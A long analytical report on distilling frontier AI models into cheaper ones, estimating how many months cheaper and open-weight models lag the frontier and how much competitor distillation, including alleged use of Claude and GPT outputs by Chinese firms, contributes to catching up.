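In October 2026 an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times compared Chinese AI companies to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may at times move faster than the boat but never overtakes it.

Frontier companies and their followers learn from different material. Companies at the frontier have no better model to learn from and have nearly exhausted the text on the internet, so they depend on reinforcement learning (RL), which is expensive. American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for RL and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. A follower can train on the leader's results and skip most of the trial and error, so it learns faster than the leader did. But this advantage lasts only while there is something to copy, so if the leader slows down, the follower does too.

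Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, acted on this argument. According to the Chinese technology blog LatePost, he told staff in July that ByteDance would not use distillation to improve its models, because it could at best keep closing the gap and would hardly ever let the company surpass the frontier. He acknowledged that the company was falling behind as a result, which it can withstand because it has other sources of revenue. Researchers at Chinese laboratories gave the newspaper another reason for doubt. If AI systems begin to build their own successors, the work may need sophisticated infrastructure that companies relying on distillation will not have.

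A developer that compresses its own model can make a closer copy than ByteDance could have made of another company's model. But in both cases the copy's abilities come from the teacher, so a company still needs another source of new abilities, however well it compresses its best model.

The student may also end up with fewer facts and skills than its teacher, because it has fewer parameters to store them in and its training has to favour some over others. MiniLLM, for example, is designed to produce a few kinds of reliable answer rather than many kinds of unreliable ones. A student can then match its teacher on the tasks its developer chose to train and test, but do much worse on the rest. This loss of breadth could matter a great deal in research, where nobody knows in advance what knowledge a problem will need.

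Eth and Davidson also give a reason to hold this view, although they were arguing for something else. When a company learns to train models more efficiently, it can make a model as good as the old one that costs less to run, or spend the same money on a better one. Their examples are OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was mostly a cheaper GPT-3.5, and GPT-4, a more capable successor. They observe that developers do both but are generally much more excited by better models, and tend to use the most powerful model available in their own work.

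Choosing the better model can even reduce the number of copies. Under a rule that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, a developer with a larger training budget should increase model size and training data by the same factor. A fourfold gain in training efficiency works like a fourfold larger budget, so the developer would double both. The new model then costs about twice as much to run, so the same chips can run only about half as many copies, unless running costs per parameter have fallen. Eth and Davidson also warn against counting the whole training gain twice, as both lower running costs and greater ability.

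They do not see this as a reason for pessimism. In their accounting, a smarter researcher contributes to progress just as an additional one does, and they think gains in ability have mattered more than gains in efficiency. If so, much of the acceleration they expect would come from better frontier models, and distillation would play a smaller part.

### Teacher and student as a ladder

A teacher's ability depends partly on how much computing power it spends on a problem, though both arguments so far treat it as fixed. A model can make many attempts, explore alternatives or write a long reasoning trace, and so solve problems that it would fail if it had to answer at once. Training a student on the best of these results can therefore teach it to do things that the teacher cannot do quickly.

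Branwen applied this to OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, in a comment quoted by Willison (2025). Branwen wrote that much of the purpose of such a model was "not to deploy it, but to generate training data for the next model". Each solution that o1 found became a training example for its successor, o3. If o1 reached the answer after many wrong turns, its developer could remove them and train the next model to take the direct route.

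Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 10,000 tokens. A solution then takes a million tokens on average. The developer trains the model on several thousand of these solutions, and it now succeeds half the time, so a solution takes 20,000 tokens, a fiftieth as many. The developer can use the freed compute to run more copies on the same kind of problem, or it can use a million tokens per solution again, this time on harder problems that the old model almost never solved. If it keeps moving to harder problems and training on the solutions, it produces a series of models, each trained on the solutions that took the previous model the most tokens.

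Branwen argued that the two steps depend on each other. Extra search raises a model's score immediately, but the gains soon level off. After that, a developer does better to improve the model that guides the search, using data the search provides. He pointed to Go programs, which became stronger than any human and cheap to run. He expected something similar for language models, with the running cost of a superior system falling from a thousand times today's level to a hundred times, then ten, and eventually below today's level.

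If he is right, a company may have little reason to sell its most expensive model. The chips that would serve it to customers could instead produce training data for cheaper models, and the public would see only those. An outsider comparing the models on sale would then underestimate how far ahead the teacher was, and might mistake a student for a model trained without a teacher.

The ladder is compatible with much of the water-skier argument. In both, new abilities come from expensive trial and error, and cheap models then learn them from the models that result. But the water-skier is pulled by somebody else's boat, whereas a company on the ladder does its own searching and then learns from the results. Its student is a cheaper copy of the teacher's best work and also the next model to search with. The ladder also describes how cheaper models could lead to better ones, which Davidson and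 Houlden's calculation does not.

The ladder works only if the developer can recognise a good result. A game of Go has a winner and code can be tested, but there is no comparable check for whether a research question was worth asking. If the check is unreliable, the student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its successes, and further rounds can make those mistakes worse. Branwen himself wrote that until models showed that their new skills carried over to very different tasks, o1-style training might only raise benchmark scores once and then leave progress at its usual pace.

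### Where the views disagree

The views differ on seven questions, and some answers could favour one view for coding and another for the rest of research.

1. How soon does a cheaper model reach a level that a frontier model has just reached? The water-skier argument allows for a short lag, but not for one that shrinks to nothing.

2. How much of the catching up is due to distillation? Better algorithms, better data and more chips would also help a cheap model improve. If they account for most of it, cheap models could keep improving without a strong teacher, and the comparison with the water-skier would fail. If distillation accounts for most of it, somebody has to keep paying for the expensive models.

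3. What can a smaller model hold? In the toy model the cheaper researchers are exactly as good as the expensive ones. If a smaller model necessarily loses breadth, the loss may appear only on tasks outside the usual tests.

4. Can a student surpass its teacher? A student that copies everything a teacher writes has no obvious way to do so. A student that trains only on the teacher's successes might, and the ladder depends on it.

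5. Can a developer turn the results of search and long reasoning into a model that no longer needs them? The examples from Go and from mathematics have clear right answers. The disagreement is about how much other work resembles them, and whether the gains continue over many rounds or stop after one or two.

6. How many automated researchers does a fixed compute budget support? The toy model puts all the chips to work running researchers and turns every gain in efficiency into more of them. In practice the same chips also have to run experiments, train new models and, on the ladder, produce the next round of training data. A cheaper researcher that needs ten times as many tokens to finish a task may save nothing.

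7. Can AI research run on distilled models, or does it need the frontier model? Routine coding and experiments may not need the best model, but if a few good decisions determine most of the progress, a company would do better to give its chips to a small number of its best models.

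## How long a frontier capability takes to reach a cheaper model

When the best model reaches a new level of performance, a cheaper model usually gets there within about a year. Open-weight models from competitors are four to ten months behind the frontier, depending on the test. Developers' own mid-sized models match their larger ones in roughly three to seven months, and models small enough to run on a single graphics card take about a year. The price of reaching a given test score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. All these figures are based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, and cheap models often do better on benchmarks than in real work.

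### Turning a gap in scores into months

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning traces improved by about 6 points a year.

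This rate converts a gap in points into a lag:

lag in months ≈ 12 × gap / 14

One point equals a little under a month of frontier progress, so a gap of 8 points is a lag of about seven months. At the older rate of 6 points a year, the same gap would have been a lag of 16 months. The lag can therefore shrink because the frontier is moving faster, even if cheap models are as many points below it as before.

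Epoch AI found that from January to late May 2026, the best open-weight model scored an average of 8 points below the best closed model, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. It reports a lag of four months, not seven, because it measures time directly instead of inferring it from the score gap. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the frontier model of the time was not significantly better. It resamples the benchmark scores many times and treats the two models as level if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model to have the higher score increases the lag to six months.

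Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, shows the difference. It scored 151.0 when it was released on 20 April 2026, and the best score at the time was 158.6. The formula gives a lag of 6.5 months. But the frontier rises in jumps, and it passed 151 on 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised the record from 150.3 to 153.1. The lag from that day is five months. It falls to just over four months if the lenient test also treats Kimi K2.6 as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the count then starts at the next record, on 11 December.

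The four-month average is slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI had found for January 2023 to October 2025. The gap then narrowed in the summer. In July, Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3, about five points below the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Its lag was 4.4 months, whether calculated with the formula or from the date the frontier first passed that score.

### Open-weight models from competitors

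Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for cheap ones. Many are too large to run on an ordinary computer, but they tend to cost less to build and run than the closed models they compete with. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Moonshot used less than a tenth as much computing power to train Kimi K2.5 as OpenAI used to train GPT-5.

Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model. Z.ai, a Chinese company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and claimed that its coding ability was between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had released in the previous two months. Others tested it independently:

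- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers coding, science, mathematics and cybersecurity. CAISI is the United States government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.
- AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested it on narrow hacking tasks and on longer exercises.
- Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, averaged four tests of agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools.
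- In a comparison based on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another average of well-known benchmarks, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, looked for the first closed model to reach the same score.

| Measure | Closed model at GLM-5.2's level | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own claim for coding | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 or less |
| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
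| Narrow hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
| Average of four agent tests | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| CAISI's overall assessment | GPT-5.2 | 6 |
| ECI, from the date the frontier passed its score | Gemini 3 Pro | 7 |
| Longer hacking exercises | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 |

The shortest lag is the developer's own claim, and one of the longest was measured on long tasks, which are closest to what an automated researcher would do. Other measurements from autumn 2026 agree with the longer figures. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, and open-weight models about seven months behind in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

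Researchers disagree about whether the lag is shrinking. Cloutier and colleagues split the history of language models into eras and timed how long open models took to match each era's first leading model. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model of its era, after 8.5 months. In the current era, which they date from Claude Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but there have been only three eras, and the fall from 8.5 months to six is much less than half.

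*How far behind are open models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a different method. Its researchers set a series of thresholds on each of 17 benchmarks, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months for each. By this measure, the lag was shortest when R1 appeared and has grown since. In cybersecurity, however, open models have been catching up. AISI's latest estimate of the lag is four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier models.

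Lags measured from release dates can be too short, because a closed model exists inside the company before its release. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model, and spent part of that time on safety testing. If competitors spend less time on testing, the real lag is longer than the measured one. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that the delay for Claude Fable 5 was at most 114 days, which would add up to 114 days to the lag of an open model released as soon as it was ready.

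### Smaller models from the same developer

A company's own models are a better guide to how fast it can compress its work. In the table below, the lag is the time between a smaller model's release and the release of the developer's first larger model with at least the same ECI score from Epoch AI.

| Smaller model | Released | Larger model that had reached its score | Released | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
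| Claude Sonnet 5 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | May 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | July 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | March 2026 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | March 2026 | o3 | April 2025 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | July 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 13.5 |

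Each model's score is uncertain by about two points in either direction, or nearly two months of progress at the frontier, so small differences in the table mean little. It is still plausible that mid-sized models such as Sonnet and Flash match a larger model within a few months, while the smallest, such as Nano and Flash-Lite, take about a year.

By the time a cheaper model matches a frontier model, the developer has usually released a better one. When Claude Sonnet 5 caught up with Opus 4.7, Anthropic had already released Claude Fable 5, which scored 6.6 points higher, a gap equal to nearly six months of progress. OpenAI released all three sizes of GPT-5.6 together, and the smallest, Luna, scored 4.9 points below the largest, Sol, which put it about four months behind. At the prices Willison recorded, Luna cost a fifth as much per token as Sol.

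GPT-6.1 Sol came out while GPT-6 Astra was still OpenAI's flagship. If independent tests confirm that Sol equals Astra in coding, the lag in coding is shorter than any in the table.

Epoch's scores don't measure how developers trained the smaller models, so a short lag may be due as much to better data or algorithms as to distillation. DeepSeek is a clearer case because it labels its students as distilled. It released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B in January 2025, together with its teacher, R1. In May it released an updated R1 and a new 8-billion-parameter student on the same day. When a company distils its own model, the student can therefore be ready by the time the teacher is released, and the important question is how much of the teacher's ability the student lacks.

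### Models that fit on one graphics card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models able to run on a single high-end gaming card, such as NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which then cost under $2,500, were 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. The researchers compared open models of up to about 33 billion parameters with the best closed models on four measures: GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions; MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge of many subjects; the Artificial Analysis index; and LMArena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

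Some examples from their data:

- Microsoft's Phi-4, with about 15 billion parameters, scored 57.5% on GPQA Diamond in December 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 54% six months earlier.
- LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion parameters, scored 74% in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75% seven months earlier.
- Alibaba's Qwen3-30B scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, one point above o1's score from eight months earlier.

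None of the small models came close to the best closed models of the time. GPT-5 scored 85% on GPQA Diamond and 69 on the Artificial Analysis index in August 2025.

DeepSeek took four months to get nearly the same benchmark scores from a student with a quarter of the parameters. Its January student had about 33 billion parameters and scored 62% on GPQA Diamond, 74% on MMLU-Pro and 41 on the Artificial Analysis index. The smaller May student scored 61%, 74% and 42. DeepSeek had improved the teacher in the meantime, but it also built the second student on a newer Alibaba model, so the gain was not due to distillation alone.

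More recent scores suggest a lag at the upper end of Epoch's range or beyond it. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B, released in April 2026, has an ECI score of 145.0, which o3 was the first model to pass, 12 months earlier. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from the same month, scores 142.4, which o1 reached 15 months earlier. Qwen, the larger of the two, takes up 17.5 gigabytes at four bits per weight and fits easily on such a card. These scores do not prove that small models are falling further behind, because the ECI combines more tests than Epoch used in 2025 and its margins of error are wide. Qwen's score could plausibly match models released between 10 and 16 months before it.

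### Where benchmark scores mislead

A model's benchmark score can overstate its ability if the questions accidentally end up in its training data or if developers deliberately train it on very similar tasks. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small open models for specific benchmarks, so these models may lag behind the frontier in real use by somewhat more than 6 to 12 months.

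The lag between a frontier model and a small model that matches it can depend on the test. Tencent's Hunyuan-4B, released in August 2025 with about 4 billion parameters, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1-mini from 11 months earlier. But on MMLU-Pro it scored 52%, only two points more than Claude 2.1 from 20 months earlier. The difference could come from tuning or from a small model's limited capacity to store facts, since MMLU-Pro covers far more subjects.

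Private benchmarks are harder to tune to because their questions are not public. *How far behind are open models* finds that open models are eight to ten months behind on eight private benchmarks but only four to six months behind on nine public ones. The private group includes the hardest tests, such as METR's time horizons and FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of math problems. The page also includes a guess that the lag is even longer in real work, because closed developers learn more from paying customers and depend less on test scores.

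The true difference in lag between private and public tests may be smaller than measured. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through other companies' servers, where faulty settings can lower the scores. OpenAI had access to some FrontierMath problems, which may have raised its models' scores. Both would make the lag on private tests look longer than it is. However, the method counts a threshold only after an open model has crossed it, so the average leaves out abilities that no open model has matched yet.

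CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2 avoid the problem of faulty servers because CAISI staff downloaded the model and ran it on their own machines. They also reproduced some of Z.ai's published results to check the settings. On three public mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored between 95.5% and 98.6%, close to GPT-5.5's 96.4% to 100%. On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing software bugs, GLM-5.2 scored 75% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. The gap was much larger on PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

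Tuning may be one reason for the much larger gap on PortBench. Another may be that the mathematics tests are now too easy to separate the two models, while PortBench is hard enough. Either way, a short lag on easy public tests is weak evidence of a short lag on difficult work.

The lag also tends to be longer on long tasks. It was seven months in AISI's longer exercises. In November 2025, METR measured a time horizon of 58 minutes for Moonshot's Kimi K2, which a comment on *How far behind are open models* put at about the level of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from nine months earlier.

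Even a good average of agent tests can rank the less useful model higher. Cloutier and colleagues still use Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Moonshot's Kimi K3 scores higher on their four tests. They explain that Anthropic has built better tools around its model, and that developers can raise their scores on public tests by creating training tasks that closely resemble those tests.

### The falling price of a given result

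Researchers can measure how fast the cost of reaching a given score falls, rather than when a cheaper model reaches that score. Their estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 900 per year because they measure different costs.

The simplest measure is the price per token of the cheapest model with a given score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that this price fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, but by different amounts for different tasks. At three levels of performance, it fell by about 9, 40 and 900 times a year. In MIRI's analysis of the Artificial Analysis index, the median fall in token prices across score levels was about 37 times a year.

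The cost of running a model depends on how many tokens it uses as well as the price per token. In MIRI's comparison of two Qwen models, the newer one cost $0.60 per million output tokens and the older one $0.40. But the newer model, which writes reasoning traces, needed about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, while the older one needed 8.5 million. The whole run therefore cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one. The newer model also scored higher, so the comparison is not at equal performance.

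Gundlach and colleagues (2025) took the number of tokens into account and found that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of this came from cheaper chips and from competition, which cuts profit margins. To isolate the effect of better algorithms, they looked only at open models, which many companies host at competing prices, and removed the gains from cheaper hardware. The remaining improvement was about threefold a year, close to Eth and Davidson's estimate of fourfold.

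| Cost of reaching a given score | Fall per year |
|---|---|
| Price per token | 9 to 900 times, depending on the score |
| Price of completing the tests | 5 to 10 times |
| The same, for open models and without gains from hardware | About 3 times |
| Computing power for training | 16 to 57 times |

The last row is MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, MIRI identified the models that set a new low in the training compute used to reach it, then fitted a line to estimate how fast that low fell. The rates for individual scores ranged from about 2 times a year to about 30,000 times, with a median of 16 and a weighted average of 57. MIRI kept its overall estimate at 20 times a year rather than adopting the weighted average.

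One reader objected that the trend depended on two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. The reader argued that their developers had used enormous amounts of computing power to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily beat them. When the author repeated the calculation without the two models, the average fell from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. The reader accepted that the objection was wrong, but still considered the method unreliable because its results varied so widely.

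Three other problems make the estimate overstate how fast the cost of reproducing an ability falls. Newer models are more likely to be tuned to the tests, and the questions have had more time to leak into training data. Newer models also write longer reasoning traces, so some of the money apparently saved in training is spent on running them instead. Still, the reader's forecast of about 13 times a year was close to the author's 20.

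Both forecasts were for the computing power needed to train a model that scored 65 on the index by 29 September 2026. Artificial Analysis has since moved the index to harder tests, on which GLM-5.2 scored only 51 in June. A score of 65 therefore now requires much better performance than it did in the forecasts.

The price of completing the tests is the most useful of these measures for estimating how many copies a company can run, because it includes every token. If that price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, the same budget buys 2.2 to 3.2 times as much work at a fixed level after six months. If it falls only threefold, as Gundlach and colleagues found when they removed the gains from hardware, the same budget buys 1.7 times as much. The threefold rate is the better guide for a company with a fixed stock of chips, which cannot benefit from cheaper hardware. Even this rate applies to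 test questions, most of which are shorter and easier to check than research.

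## How much of the catching up is due to distillation

A cheap model can trail a frontier model closely without having been trained on its outputs. Its developer may have read the same papers, hired people who worked on the frontier model, collected better data, designed a more efficient network or bought more chips. Each of these shortens the lag, and benchmark scores alone are not enough to determine which were responsible.

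Most public evidence is about companies distilling a competitor's model, especially Chinese companies distilling American models. Less is publicly known about distillation within a single company. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) says that frontier companies routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers, but that doesn't show how much of a small model's ability comes from its teacher.

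### Why the lag cannot settle the question

A company with a fixed fraction of the leader's computing power would stay behind by a fixed time even if it copied nothing. A simple formula shows why. Let G be the leader's computing power for training divided by the follower's, and let g be the factor by which the leader's effective computing power (chips multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows each year. Let A be the factor by which copying of every kind stretches the follower's chips. Then

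lag in months = 12 × ln(G/A) / ln(g)

Suppose G and g are both 10 and the follower copies nothing, so A is 1. The lag is then 12 months, and it stays there as long as both companies grow at the same rate. If the measured lag is six months, A must be about 3.2. But A is a product of several factors. The lag would be six months whether distillation supplied all of the 3.2 or only a factor of 1.6, with published ideas and new staff supplying the other factor of two.

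A tenfold G is realistic for some companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The essay also offers a weak guess that the gap in ability between Chinese and American companies has changed little over time because the overall gap in their computing power has changed little. If so, we would expect a steady lag with or without distillation.

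### Ideas, people and chips

Epoch AI's essay examines three ways a company with a tenth of the computing power might keep up: inventing better methods, copying the leader's methods, and training on the leader's outputs. It argues that each closes the gap only if it helps the poorer company more than the richer one, because doubling everyone's efficiency would leave the gap at tenfold.

Invention probably doesn't explain the catching up, because richer companies have advantages there too. DeepSeek has produced well-known innovations, including a network design that saves memory, and a shortage of chips pushes a company to try risky ideas that might save a lot of computing power. But AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, so a richer company can test more ideas, and some innovations help more in larger training runs. Richer companies can also outbid others for staff.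 Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Hindustan Times reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers, judged by papers at the field's main conference, are of Chinese origin, but Epoch AI observes that most of those who go to American institutions stay there.

Copying methods has a better record. Within seven months of its release, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, although DeepMind had published little about how it worked. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less computing power for training.

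Epoch AI still doubts that this could make up for a tenfold gap. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run, and the leader would keep improving its models during that time. MiniMax and Z.ai spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, which they would not need to do if they could copy finished recipes. Leaders also learn from followers, especially when the followers publish their models.

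The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) adds industrial espionage and acquiring more chips as routes to catching up. Any estimate of distillation's contribution has to allow for all these routes.

### Estimates of what distillation is worth

Epoch AI thinks training on the leader's outputs is the most promising of the three routes it considers, but calls the evidence patchy. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the students reached scores on GPQA Diamond that would otherwise have taken several times more computing power in pretraining. Their scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, would have taken at least a hundred times more. Such a large difference between the two tests suggests that the students had learned what one test rewards.

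Distillation saves less in broader comparisons. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do much worse on some other benchmarks.

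One of these figures is a saving in training data and another is a saving in parameters, and neither converts neatly into computing power. So the essay concludes only that distillation probably makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. A company that cares only about a few skills can save much more because, as CNAS notes, it can choose questions that target those skills.

Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington told the Economist, in an article republished by Hindustan Times, that the gap between Chinese and American models could almost double without distillation. Researchers quoted in the same article put the gap at three to six months, so without distillation it could grow to almost six to twelve months. The article does not give a calculation behind Khan's estimate.

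The formula allows a rough comparison of the two estimates. If the leader's effective computing power grows tenfold a year, three extra months of lag correspond to a factor of 1.8 in computing power, and six extra months to a factor of 3.2. With fivefold growth, the factors are 1.5 and 2.2. Khan's estimate is therefore at or a little below the low end of Epoch AI's "several times". The two estimates roughly agree, but both are informed guesses and may draw on the same few facts. If they are right, distillation nearly halves the lag, and other causes explain why Chinese companies would be less than a year behind without it.

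People closer to the dispute disagree more sharply. An American official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the operations of Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side estimated distillation's share, and each has an interest in the answer it gave.

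ByteDance gave up distillation and, according to its founder, fell behind. This is the closest thing to an experiment on how much distillation contributes. It suggests that distillation matters, but nobody outside the company can check how much of the shortfall has other causes.

### What the message counts can show

Companies that own the teachers can count suspicious messages. In February 2026 Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax alone accounted for more than 13 million, according to Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*. By September Anthropic's count had grown to more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026)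 gives figures for four of them:

| Company | Exchanges that Anthropic attributes to it | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | More than 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | More than 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | More than 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | More than 3.4 million | June to July |

Alibaba accounts for about four-fifths of the total in the table. Some of the growth since February may come from better detection.

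Exchanges with a model can also serve purposes other than producing training data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and presented the replies as those of its Kimi model. Those replies served customers, whether or not Moonshot also kept them for training. Anthropic also alleges that Alibaba used Claude to develop training infrastructure and do research on model design. If so, Alibaba also gained research labour that would have helped it even if it had never trained a model on Claude's text.

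The amount of text is also a poor guide to the benefit. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 required around 4 billion tokens, and that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Claude. Over 13 million exchanges, that is nearly 8,000 tokens each. At the same length, Alibaba's exchanges would contain more than a trillion tokens, almost 300 times the amount needed to distil R1. The effect is unlikely to be 300 times as large, because in Thinking Machines Lab's experiment a student's score rose by a roughly constant amount each time the number of examples doubled, and a factor of 300 is only about eight doublings.

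OpenAI reported in September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and attributed a core group to people linked to Moonshot. Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. The Information, a technology publication, later claimed that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra to train their newest models. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* points out that this claim rests largely on anonymous sources, that nobody has independently published server logs or training data, and that similar outputs alone do not establish that one model learned from another. Some Chinese models sometimes call themselves Claude or ChatGPT, but this does not establish distillation either, since a model could pick up those names from text on the internet.

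Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from research into ordinary industrial use. In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described using GPT-4o, by then nearly two years old, to write plans for coordinating AI agents on programming problems. Projects like these give a small model a useful skill cheaply, but they cannot explain how a Chinese model gets within months of the frontier.

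Better defences might eventually provide a cleaner test of how much distillation contributes. Anthropic says that new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect from its models by 90% to 99%. If those data explain much of the catching up, Chinese models trained afterwards should fall further behind. But sources cited by IBTimes UK say that the distillers turned to OpenAI's models instead, which would weaken the test.

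### Learning from text without probabilities

Distillation between companies may not achieve much, partly because an outsider generally gets only the teacher's text, without its probabilities or its corrections of the student's own writing.

Rodriguez (2026), who writes a machine learning newsletter, takes up this objection. He had argued that copying whole texts from the teacher is the wrong method, because a student working alone drifts from what the teacher would write. But he points out that this method produced the most important result in distilling reasoning, in which small models began to reason like models ten times their size. DeepSeek used it with R1, and one of the small students went from 14.6% to 45.8% on a popular mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the teacher.

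Part of the explanation is that a teacher's text loses less information than it seems to. Where the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.99, that token gives the student nearly all the information in the full list of probabilities. The loss is concentrated where the teacher spreads probability across several tokens. Similar choices occur thousands of times in different texts, and training averages over them, so the student can approximate the missing probabilities.

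Text from a frontier model is also cheap. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) gives a price of $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable. At that price, 4 billion tokens cost $200,000 and 100 billion cost $5 million. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a follower can waste many of the tokens it buys and still spend far less.

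The objection still has some force. A developer that owns the teacher model can have the student write text and the teacher correct it, which takes far less computation than training the student on the teacher's texts. Nathan Lambert, a researcher whom Epoch AI cites, also argues that reasoning well across many kinds of task takes large-scale RL. A follower that distils still has to build the means to run that training.

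### Exact reasoning against visible output

Companies guard their models' reasoning traces because they assume that a competitor could learn more from them than from finished answers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, tested that assumption by measuring how much additional cybersecurity skill a student gains when it can train on the teacher's exact reasoning. Every training run started from the same pretrained student, so the results can't be explained by differences in network, pretraining data or chips, which confuse comparisons between companies.

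The students learned from a teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. One version trained on the teacher's exact reasoning traces, and the other on what a user normally sees: final responses, summaries of the reasoning, and the teacher's interactions with its software tools. OpenAI trained the students with supervised fine-tuning and then RL, and compared them at different inference budgets, meaning limits on the computing power they could use to answer.

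After supervised fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better, but further RL removed most of that advantage. OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* reports that the trace student then stayed ahead only at the largest budget OpenAI tested, and that the other student did better at smaller budgets. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* describes the result slightly more favorably, as an advantage that persisted at higher budgets. Neither article gives the size of the differences.

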